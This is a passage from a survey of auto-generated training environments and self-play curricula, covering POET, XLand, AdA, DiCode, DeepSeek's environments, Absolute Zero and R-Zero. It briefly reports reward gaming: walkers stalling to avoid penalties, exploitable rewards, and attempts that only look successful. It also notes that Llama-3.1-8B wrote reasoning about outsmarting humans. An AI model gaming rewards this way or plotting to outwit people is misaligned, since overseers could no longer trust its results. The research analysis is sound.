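4. At intervals, the program tests the walkers on one another's courses, both as they are and after one step of training. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

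Up to 20 courses are active at a time, and the oldest drops out when a new one needs the space.

The last step matters because a walker can settle into a bad habit. In one run, the first walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. In round 400, POET created a course with small stumps and started a copy of this walker on it. The copy kept stumbling but eventually learned to stand up and jump, and in round 1,175 POET moved it back to the flat course to replace the crouching walker. After more training there, it scored 349. When Wang and colleagues gave the crouching walker the same amount of training without transfers, it scored 309 and never stood up.

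POET's developers also tested whether a walker could learn its harder courses directly. They trained new walkers from scratch on three courses that POET had solved, with wide gaps, rugged slopes and high stumps. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points. The best of five attempts on each course scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle until time ran out, to avoid the penalty for falling.

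A gradual curriculum began on flat ground and raised the settings towards those of the target course. It often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes, but not for the other two. POET without transfers solved no courses in the hardest class.

The comparison favours POET in two ways, however. All the test courses were ones POET had already solved, and POET offers no guarantee of reaching a course chosen in advance. The gradual curriculum also got only as much training as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target, not counting the other branches POET had to maintain. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and produced a collection of specialists instead of one good walker, whereas ACCEL evolves levels for a single student.

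### Enhanced POET

POET eventually ran out of new courses because its settings allow only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations change the network's weights and add nodes and connections. The first courses are flat or sloping, and mutations can make later ones increasingly jagged.

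These courses have no stump height or gap width to compare, so the program needed another way to recognise a new one. Enhanced POET treats a course as new if it puts the walkers in a new order. For example, three walkers might come first, second and third on flat ground, which the program records as 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If they finish in the same order on bumpy ground, the distance between the two courses is 0, however different they look. On a course with stumps, the walker that came last might come first because it walks with one leg raised. If the order is exactly reversed, the distance is

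√(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

A course's novelty is its average distance from the five most similar courses, including retired ones.

This measure works for any environment in which agents get scores. On the original type of course, it produced the same variety as the hand-written measure but took 82% more computation. A stricter test for transfers, which requires an agent from another environment to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, saved about 20% of the computation.

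To check whether the process was still producing anything new, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that passed the difficulty filter against every walker so far and were later solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds for the original POET but was still rising at 60,000 for Enhanced POET, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Most of the difference probably comes from the new way of drawing terrain, since the new novelty measure didn't increase variety on the old courses. Wang and colleagues expect that even Enhanced POET will eventually run out of courses that a walker can physically cross. Each Enhanced POET run took about 12 days on 750 cores, roughly three and a half times the processor time of the original.

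### Environments written as code

POET can reshape the ground but can't add a moving bridge or a ball. A language model that writes the environment as a program can add both. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and builds on OMNI, in which a language model judges which tasks are interesting.

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that its simulated robots have learned or failed. A language model receives a group of similar tasks from this archive and describes a new one in English, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes Python code that puts the robot at the start of the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the attempt if the robot falls off. If the code produces an error, the model gets the error message and up to five tries to fix the code. Another language model call compares the new task with the most similar ones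 in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. A robot then trains on the task, and a success detector decides whether the robot has learned it.

Faldor and colleagues report that the system kept inventing new kinds of tasks and adjusted their difficulty to what the robots had learned. Each task gets its own specialist robot, as in POET, so the improvement is in the supply of tasks. To save computing power, they demonstrated the method on a robot with only six actions.

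*Eurekaverse* (2024) applies the idea to a four-legged robot learning parkour. A language model writes code for obstacle courses, the robot trains on them in simulation, and its results guide the next set of courses. Robots trained this way outperformed robots trained on courses designed by people, and their skills carried over to a physical robot. The physical test is a stronger check than simulation because errors in the simulated physics would hurt real-world performance.

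*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses generated levels to prepare a single agent for a fixed game, Craftax. The player must find food, make tools and armour, and fight through a series of underground floors. The paper's program, DiCode, builds each new level from an earlier one. It looks for earlier levels that the agent solves at least half the time but whose offspring the agent solves less than a quarter of the time, and chooses among them by learnability. DiCode therefore keeps searching for a next step where previous attempts have failed.

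The language model receives the rules of Craftax, a description of the chosen level and the agent's success rates, both on that level and on each achievement in the full game. It writes a description of the new level and then the code, which can change the map, the agent's starting equipment, the goal and some of the rules, such as how much damage monsters do. One early level supplied workstations and materials for making iron armour, and a later version removed them. The system has the agent play each new level briefly and discards the level if its code crashes. About 60% of the generated levels pass.

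The agent also needs an incentive to pursue the new goal. Craftax gives rewards for simple things like eating and collecting resources, and an agent can earn those rewards while ignoring the goal. A low success rate would then not reliably indicate to the language model that the level was too hard. DiCode therefore gives a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game.

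After two billion steps of training, DiCode's agents had a mean return of 48.55 on 1,024 new Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training with no curriculum. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and sometimes defeated two kinds of enemy that no other agents beat. Prioritized Level Replay and Sampling for Learnability did no better than ordinary training, but they could only choose between random maps and couldn't change the rules or the agent's equipment.

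Mitsides and colleagues also removed or weakened parts of the method:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method, with a 235-billion-parameter model | 48.55 |
| Random choice of the level to build on | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
| Model chooses the goal but changes nothing else | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training | 41.59 |
| Model gets no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

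The generated levels didn't help at all when the language model had no information about the agent. Choosing the starting level at random lowered the mean return only slightly, but the agents then almost never defeated the two difficult enemies.

All versions trained for the same number of game steps, but DiCode took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9. Compiling the code for new levels took over 14 of DiCode's hours, and the language model ran on four additional graphics processors. The study doesn't show how much ordinary training would have improved with the extra time.

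### Choosing tasks by watching the agent

DiCode's language model receives only success rates as information about the agent, and these can hide progress. A team that always loses may have been one mistake away from winning. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, therefore gave a language model recordings of the agents.

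The agents control troops in battles in the game StarCraft II. After each stage of training, the model receives a video of one battle, their win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and chooses a map and difficulty level for the next stage. It sometimes names a map that doesn't exist, so another program replaces invalid names with the most similar valid one. In one case, the agents had a 0% win rate but had gained a clear advantage in numbers before faltering against the last enemy. The model kept them on the same task, and their win rate rose to about 80%.

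Pantè and colleagues then trained the agents further on three held-out maps and measured their win rates:

| Earlier training | 10 marines against 11 | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks chosen from video and text | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Tasks chosen from text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |

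Two versions of Prioritized Level Replay reached at most 4% on any of the maps. Video made a clear difference on the second map but added almost nothing on the first. On the third, the margins of error for video and random tasks overlap. The test also provides little evidence about inventing environments, since the model could only choose from 12 existing maps at different difficulty levels. The model's advantage is that it took only about 1% of the running time.

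### Learned world models

All these systems still need a simulator that people have written. A learned world model replaces that simulator. It is a neural network that predicts what the agent will see next, given what it has just seen and done, so the agent can practise in the predicted environment.

Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned to generate playable two-dimensional worlds from videos of platform games, without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. Later that year, Genie 2 generated three-dimensional worlds. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, can generate a world from a text description in real time and keep it consistent for a few minutes.

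In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) noted that nobody had yet shown that large world models trained on internet data were useful for training general agents. They tested whether agents could be trained in a world model on a smaller scale, with seven Procgen games. They first trained the world model on recordings of expert, average and random play. It predicts the next image from the last four images and actions, while other networks predict the reward and whether the episode has ended.

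The agent trains entirely inside the world model, starting each episode from a recorded image and acting for a random number of steps. Prioritized Level Replay stores the starting image and the number of steps, and gives priority to episodes that went better than the agent predicted. Güzel and colleagues report significantly better results on new levels than with earlier methods. However, the curriculum can only select starting points from the recordings, so it can't specify a particular obstacle as DiCode can.

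SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, combines generated worlds with tasks proposed by a model. According to the company's November 2025 announcement, SIMA 2 first learns from human demonstrations and then practises in games that are new to it. Google's Gemini model proposes a task and estimates a reward for the attempt, and the next version of the agent trains on the stored results. Google DeepMind also used this process in worlds generated by Genie 3. The company released SIMA 2 only as a limited research preview and acknowledged that the agent has difficulty with long, multi-step tasks. Because Gemini both sets the tasks and scores the attempts, an attempt that only looks successful could become training data.

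### Faulty worlds and limited novelty

Code that runs may still describe the wrong task. If the reward for crossing a bridge measures only forward movement, a robot could earn it by walking along the ground beside the bridge. Neither OMNI-EPIC's repair loop nor DiCode's trial run would catch this, because both check for crashes. A success detector can catch it only if the detector is reliable. Faldor and colleagues tried video models as success detectors and found them not reliable enough, according to Pantè and colleagues.

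Generated code can also contain physics that nobody asked for. On the Claude agents' islands, for example, thrown blocks inherited velocity. That effect was harmless, but a similar one in a robot's training environment could teach the robot movements that fail on a real machine.

Errors in a learned world model are harder to find because there is no code to inspect. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, the images, rewards and episode endings are all predictions. If the reward network wrongly predicts a reward, the episode's total reward may exceed the agent's estimate, and the replay system may then select that episode for more practice. The method averages several reward predictions, which reduces the error unless they are all wrong in the same way.

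DiCode runs every level on Craftax's own engine, which prevents invented physics but also stops its language model from adding mechanics that the engine lacks. OMNI-EPIC could in principle create any environment that a computer can simulate, though Faldor and colleagues restricted it to one physics simulator. It also discards tasks that its language model classifies as uninteresting, using criteria learned from human writing. This could exclude useful tasks. POET's crouching walker, for example, learned to walk properly on flat ground after training on a course with small stumps, which a person might well have rejected as a trivial variation.

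## Very large task spaces for training one agent

POET and OMNI-EPIC train a separate specialist for each environment. In 2021 DeepMind tried to train one agent that could handle tasks it had never seen, using XLand, a simulator that can generate an enormous variety of games (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Two years later it trained another agent, AdA, in a harder version of XLand. Neither agent used a language model, but developers now train language models on large collections of generated environments too.

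### Tasks in XLand

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player and a policy for each of the other players (the co-players). The world is a walled 3D arena with floors at different heights, ramps between them, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. There are up to three players, and each carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player from the arena for three seconds. The agent sees the arena from its own viewpoint and knows its own goal, but not the goals of the co-players. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of game time.

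A goal is built from predicates, which are simple statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent sees me". Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form the goal. One example from Stooke and colleagues has two options:

(I hold a purple sphere AND I am near a yellow sphere)

OR (I am near a yellow sphere AND I see the opponent AND the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere)

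If φ is 1 for a true predicate and 0 for a false one, the reward at each step is

r = max over options of [ min over the option's predicates of φ ]

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is true. Suppose the agent is holding a purple sphere and sees an empty-handed opponent, but the yellow sphere is on the other side of the arena. Each option contains a false predicate, so the reward is 0. If the agent walks to the yellow sphere with the opponent still in view, both options become true and the reward is 1. It then earns another 1 for every step it stays in that state, up to 900 per episode.

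About 200 predicates, combined into three options of three predicates each, give more than 10^37 different two-player games. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 usable layouts. Familiar games also fit this format. In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is "I see the opponent" and the other's is "the opponent doesn't see me".

The world and the co-players determine how hard a goal is. To hold a purple sphere, the agent may only have to walk up to it, or it may have to search several floors or deal with an opponent who removes it from the arena on sight.

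### How the XLand agents trained

Most XLand tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard for any given agent. The program therefore tests each new task before training on it, with ten episodes played by the agent and ten by a control policy that chooses actions at random. It accepts the task if

- the agent seldom gets a high score,
- the agent usually beats the control policy by a set margin, and
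- the control policy gets a low average score.

For example, one possible setting rejects any task on which the agent scores above 450 in any of ten episodes. The second rule excludes tasks the agent can't yet do at all, because it scores no better on them than the random policy. Like GoalGAN's range of success rates, this filter accepts or rejects tasks but doesn't rank them.

The best thresholds for the filter change during training, since a rule that helps a beginner may hold back an expert. DeepMind therefore trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. The program periodically compared agents on a set of validation tasks. If one was clearly better than another, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. In the later generations, "clearly better" meant at least as good at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles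 of the task scores and strictly better at one of them, so an agent couldn't win by excelling at a few games and failing the rest.

DeepMind repeated the whole process for five generations. Agents in each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, a technique called distillation, while learning from their own experience. The best older agents also became co-players, much as past agents do in AlphaStar's league.

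An XLand agent can't see its reward, so whenever it moves an object, it risks leaving a rewarding state without knowing it. This discourages experiments, so the first two generations were instead rewarded for reaching the goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This resembles the "reverse" game of Alice and Bob, except that one agent plays both parts in turn.

From the third generation on, the filter selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options. It also selected tasks in which the agent had to change more things before earning any reward. Nobody had programmed these preferences, which followed from the agents' improving scores.

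### What the XLand agent could do

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. This came to 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion training steps, or about 65 full episodes per task.

Stooke and colleagues tested the agents zero-shot on 11,746 held-out tasks. Since some tasks offer far more reward than others, they divided each score by an estimate of the best score that a set of previously trained agents could achieve:

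| | Tasks with any reward | Score at the 10th percentile | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent after two generations | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Best agent after five generations | 95% | 82% | 112% |

DeepMind's announcement gives 94% and 110% for the final agent's first and last figures. A median of 112% means the agent did better than the reference agents on a typical task, but its score may still be well below the best possible. The first column is also an easy test, because a single rewarded step out of 900 counts. The remaining 5% were tasks that a person couldn't do either, such as making an opponent pick something up.

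Choosing the tasks made a large difference. Stooke and colleagues trained agents for 20 billion steps with and without the filter, and the score at the 10th percentile was about 65% lower without it. Removing the population of agents lowered that score by only about 20%. In a separate experiment with beginner agents, those that had neither the filter nor the goal-reversing reward learned nothing useful.

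The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agent's average return on them was 585 out of a possible 900. Hide-and-seek wasn't among the training games, but its parts were familiar because the agent had played games in which it had to see a co-player who was busy with something else.

In one hand-made task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, although every training world had ramps where they were needed. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. DeepMind cautioned that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occurred consistently. The agent failed when it had to build several ramps in a row.

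The agent failed at other tasks too. In one, a chasm separated the agent from its target, and the agent walked in and got stuck. No training world contained a place with no way out. In another, a co-player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent only had to lead it onto a particular floor, but never did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the opponent always held the yellow sphere, which purple beats. The agent stole the yellow sphere instead of looking for the purple one.

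To see how quickly the agent could learn such tasks, Stooke and colleagues trained it on some of the hand-made tasks for another 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes. They measured the scores against the upper limit of 900:

| Agent | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|
| New agent, 100 million steps on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent, 100 million more steps on the task | 77% |

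The agents trained from scratch scored zero on most of the tasks, but the XLand agent learned to lead its follower to the right floor, at least in an easy version of that task. This comparison does not count the XLand agent's 200 billion steps of earlier training, so the method saves computation only if the same agent later learns many tasks.

### AdA: learning the rules during the test

The XLand agent couldn't be expected to solve a task zero-shot if it couldn't know how the world worked. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) gave their agent, AdA, several attempts at each task so that it could learn how the world worked.

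"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" added production rules to XLand, each with a condition and a result. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent may see all of a rule, part of it, or only the fact that a rule exists. A typical task needs a chain of one to four rules to create the object named in the goal. Other rules are dead ends that destroy objects the agent needs. Even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules, there are more than 10^40 possible tasks. Goals became simpler, with only one predicate each.

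In one test task, the agent must hold a black cube, but the arena doesn't contain one. One pair of objects turns into the cube, and another pair disappears, which removes something the agent needs. The agent can't tell which pair is which without trying them.

An episode consists of several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at the same task. After each trial, the arena returns to its starting state but the agent keeps its memory. The agent can therefore make the wrong pair disappear in the first trial, find the right pair in the second and go straight to it in the third. Its network weights don't change during the test. Training has already taught it a general procedure for experimenting, remembering the results and using them, because this earns reward over a whole episode. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning.

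AdA used a transformer for memory. This type of network, also used in language models, can access earlier inputs directly. A standard recurrent network, which has to compress all its past inputs into a fixed-size set of numbers, hardly adapted.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. On over 80% of the tasks, its score in the last trial rose when it had more trials. It had trained with at most six trials per task, and it stopped improving after about 13. Another version, trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, kept improving over episodes of more than half an hour.

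AdA didn't adjust its exploration to the number of trials. It was told how many trials it would get, but it scored the same in the first trial whether there were one or eight. An agent with eight trials might do better overall by using the first to explore. The training may have discouraged this by rewarding every trial and discounting later rewards.

### The curriculum in AdA

For convenience, Bauer and colleagues created a pool of 25 billion tasks beforehand by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. They compared three ways of choosing training tasks from it: uniform sampling, a filter like XLand's, and Prioritized Level Replay.

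The new filter compared AdA with a control policy that did nothing, and also required AdA's scores to vary between attempts. Level replay scored tasks by prediction error, as its original version did, but used only the error from the last trial. A large error at that point suggests that the agent still hasn't worked out the task, whereas in early trials it may just mean that the agent is still experimenting.

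Both methods did much better than uniform sampling, zero-shot and after several trials. Level replay did better than the filter, especially when the agent had many trials. Both methods also chose simple tasks first and more complex ones later, although no rule required this order. The researchers did only one full training run per method, but they had trained a smaller AdA five times and found little variation between runs.

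### What happened as the number of tasks grew

Bauer and colleagues trained identical agents on two pools of tasks, one with 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) and the other with the full 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, particularly on the tasks where agents did worst. The gain was greater for agents with a 75-million-parameter transformer than for those with a 23-million-parameter one, which suggests that larger networks overfit more easily to a small pool.

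The agents trained on too few of the 25 billion combinations to have benefited from the number itself. Each accepted task supplied 30 episodes, so the 25 billion training steps covered roughly a million tasks, or less than 1% of even the smaller pool. But the same worlds and games recurred in new combinations. An agent would have met each world about 300 times on average with the smaller pool and about 25 times with the larger one. The improvement probably came from the larger pool's greater variety of worlds and games. The experiment increased both together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

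Another experiment suggests that variety matters. The researchers replaced the worlds with a single empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of its objects. This gave slightly more tasks than the 4,000 worlds, but with nothing to climb or search. Agents in the empty room got worse once the transformer had more than 42 million parameters, while those in the varied worlds kept improving up to at least 75 million, the largest size tested. The two groups imitated different teachers at the start of training, which may account for some of the difference.

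With the full pool and the same number of training steps, performance rose with the size of the transformer, from 6 million parameters to 265 million. A longer memory also helped. But larger networks need more computation per step, and when Bauer and colleagues gave every size the same total computation, the best size was about 57 million parameters. Trained from scratch, the largest network did worse than one less than a tenth of its size. It overtook the smaller network only when both began with distillation, in which they learned to imitate a teacher.

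### AdA and human players

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rules they would meet. Each person then attempted every test task once, with one to eight trials in that attempt. Each combination of task and number of trials had scores from about 19 people.

AdA's median score rose at least as steeply with additional trials as the human score did. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also compared each group with its own best result. Both groups still improved over the same few trials. The claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale is based on these results and covers only the minutes spent on a new task. AdA's main training run took four weeks on 64 specialised chips and lasted 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of game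 time. Training its teacher had already taken another week.

AdA and the human players didn't always succeed at the same tasks. In one task that people could solve, two objects had to end up side by side but vanished if the player touched them. The solution is to push them together with a third object, which AdA never discovered; such a situation almost never arose in its training. AdA could solve a task that people couldn't, which involved combining eight objects on a small plateau without knocking any off. This probably requires finer control than people have with a mouse and keyboard.

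The researchers also gave AdA a demonstration in its first trial by having someone else control its body. This helped on short routes and on tasks that needed one or two rules, but generally not on long routes or longer chains of rules, because AdA seemed to remember only part of what it had seen. A successful human demonstration of the object-pushing task didn't help either, and neither did extra training on the hand-made tasks.

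### Generated environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents work with tools such as web search, databases and code, so their training environments are mostly software. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a collection of about 85,000 tasks. Around 50,000 involve searching for information and 25,000 involve repairing software, both with real tools. For the repair tasks, DeepSeek collected reported bugs and their fixes from GitHub. It kept a bug only if the known fix made failing tests pass and didn't cause other tests to fail.

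A smaller part of the collection is closer to XLand, because a program made the environments as well as the tasks. A language model built each environment in four steps:

1. It received a category, such as planning a trip, then collected relevant data from the web and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote tools for looking things up in the database.
3. It wrote a simple task, a program that solves the task and another program that checks the answer. The solution could use only the tools, and had to pass the check.
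4. It made the task harder step by step, revising both programs and adding tools where necessary.

DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter has the same purpose as XLand's second rule, and it also removes many tasks with faulty checks. But the same language model wrote each task, its solution and its check, so if it misunderstood the task, all three could be consistent and still wrong.

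The tasks were hard even for the model that wrote them. On a sample of 50, it succeeded 12% of the time, and the best model from another company succeeded 62%. A model can write problems it usually fails because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A few lines of code can check that an itinerary stays within budget and never repeats a hotel, but finding such an itinerary may require comparing hundreds of combinations.

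DeepSeek also trained a version of the model on these generated tasks alone. This version improved substantially on three separate tests of tool use, while training only on code and search tasks brought no improvement on them. As with AdA's empty room, a large number of similar tasks did not make up for a lack of variety. But DeepSeek only compared training with and without the generated environments, so the results don't show whether 1,800 environments work better than 200.

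## Language models that write and solve their own problems

When DeepSeek's model built its own training environments, it wrote each task, the solution and the program that checked the answer, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes small programs and sets itself puzzles about them, but the Python interpreter checks the answers by running the programs.

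### How Absolute Zero works

Each puzzle starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. The solver sees some of this and has to work out the rest. There are three types of task:

- In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

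One program the model wrote takes a list of numbers and a target. It computes the list's running totals, looks for two whose difference equals the target, and returns the earlier of the two. In the abduction task, the solver was given this program and had to find an input for which it returns 1. It first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures, it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the third exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that gives the right output is accepted.

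The same program could be used for the other two types. For deduction, the solver might get the list [3, 4] and a target of 4 and have to predict the output, 3. For induction, it would get several inputs with their outputs and have to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen, so storing the visible answers wouldn't help.

A single model plays both proposer and solver. Training repeats five steps:

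1. The model sees a few of its own earlier tasks and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes an old program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. It rejects a new program that crashes, returns nothing, uses certain packages that could damage the system, or gives different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, Python's output becomes the correct answer.
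3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt.
4. As solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. As proposer, it earns more for tasks that it solves only occasionally.
5. The learning algorithm uses both rewards to adjust the model's weights.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it.

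### Scores with and without human tasks

The main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. One is the general model and the other has extra training on code. The table gives average scores on three coding tests and six maths tests, along with models that other researchers trained from the same starting points on curated tasks:

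| Model | Curated tasks | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, untrained | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| With Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| With Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in maths | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coding model, untrained | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| With Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| With AceCoder | 22,000 in coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

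The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best earlier model of this size, Open-Reasoner-Zero. However, Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained from the general version, and Absolute Zero did slightly worse than it when trained from that version too. Another model, trained from the coding version on 484,000 curated tasks, scored higher than Absolute Zero in maths, with 45.8, but only 37.2 in coding.

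Some of the tests are small. The two AIME competitions have 30 questions each, so the coding model's rise from 6.7% to 20% on the 2024 competition amounts to four more correct answers. The overall improvement is more convincing because it also appeared in other models. Coding models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points overall. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gained only 3.2, compared with 4.5 from training on curated maths questions. (It also wrote a passage of reasoning about outsmarting humans, which Zhao and colleagues flagged as a safety concern.)

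The choice of tasks also affected the results. With the general model, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.8 without induction tasks, and to 43.3 with deduction tasks alone. It also fell to 43.8 when earlier tasks were hidden from the proposer, which needs them to avoid repeating itself.

### What "zero data" means

"Zero data" means that nobody gave the model problems or answers for this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. One of its programs calculated the area of a triangle with Heron's formula, which the model could only have known from that earlier training.

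Unlike AlphaZero, Absolute Zero couldn't start from random weights, because a language model with random weights would almost never write a valid Python program. Its large gains in maths came from practice on code alone. Python puzzles can teach a model to work more carefully, but not most of the maths used in competitions, so the training probably helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

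People also chose the three task types, wrote the prompts and reward formulas, and decided to use Python to check the results. Absolute Zero removes one expensive kind of human work, writing and labelling practice problems.

### R-Zero: a vote in place of a verifier

Python can't check a maths question written in ordinary English unless somebody translates it into code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the verifier with a vote. It starts with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes maths questions and a solver that answers them, and trains them in turn.

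The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. The challenger receives the highest reward when half of the answers match that one. It loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. For example, if near-copies of a question make up a quarter of the batch, the penalty is 0.25. After training, the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one. The solver receives a reward of 1 for giving the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

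*R-Zero* raised the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9 in three rounds, while Absolute Zero reached 46.4 from the same start. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7, compared with 52.7 for Absolute Zero. Most of the gain came early. The *R-Zero* project page, which uses slightly different averages, lists the 8B model at 49.2 before training and at 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7 after the three rounds. With further rounds, scores eventually fell in every model tested.

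The vote can also be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but the solver answers 12 in five of its ten attempts and 15 in two. R-Zero records 12 as correct, gives the challenger the highest possible reward for the question, and trains the solver to produce 12 more often. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the voted answers were correct in the first round and that the share fell as the questions got harder.

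### How hard the proposer's tasks should be

The two systems reward different levels of difficulty. Absolute Zero's proposer earns

r = 1 − p, or 0 if p = 0 or p = 1

where p is the share of attempts that Python marks as correct. R-Zero's challenger earns

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

before the penalty for repetition, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The table compares both with learnability, p(1 − p):

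| p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Absolute Zero's formula gives the proposer the highest reward for tasks with the lowest success rate above zero, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The reward for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts is seven times the reward for one it gets wrong once in eight. R-Zero treats those two cases alike and, like learnability, favours questions of intermediate difficulty.

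In practice the difference is smaller, because the proposer's reward depends on a limited number of attempts. If the solver makes eight attempts at a task with a true success rate of p, Absolute Zero's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The second term is the probability that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer gets no reward. If the solver's true success rate is 1/8, this happens 34% of the time and the average reward is 0.53. At a true success rate of 1/2, the average reward is almost the same, 0.50. It peaks at 0.65 for tasks that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. With more attempts per task, the peak shifts to harder tasks.

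Both formulas can still reward problems that the solver can only answer by guessing. For example, a program could scramble its input and return the remainder after division by eight. Python gives the same output every time, so the program passes the check, but a solver that can't follow the scrambling has to guess. It succeeds one time in eight, so Absolute Zero gives the proposer a high reward.

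R-Zero has a further problem because its p measures agreement, specifically the share of the solver's answers that match the majority answer. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which uses the same reward, calls this the "vote share". Half of the solver's answers may agree because the question is suitably hard, because its wording allows two readings, or because the solver keeps making the same mistake. According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), the reward captures only how confused the solver is, so it doesn't reliably indicate whether a problem would improve the solver's use of tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for disagreement among several solvers, to steer it towards harder questions.

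R-Zero's filter removes some of the bad questions. The solver doesn't train on a question if only one or two answers in ten agree, because such a question is often ambiguous or its voted answer unreliable. Without the filter, the smaller model's average maths score fell by 1.7 points and its general reasoning score by 4.5. Removing the penalty for repetition lowered the maths score by 3.3 points.

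### Agent0: problems that need a tool

A model that writes its own problems may have difficulty writing ones far beyond its current knowledge. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a code interpreter to extend what it can do. The solver can pause mid-answer, run Python code and continue with the result.

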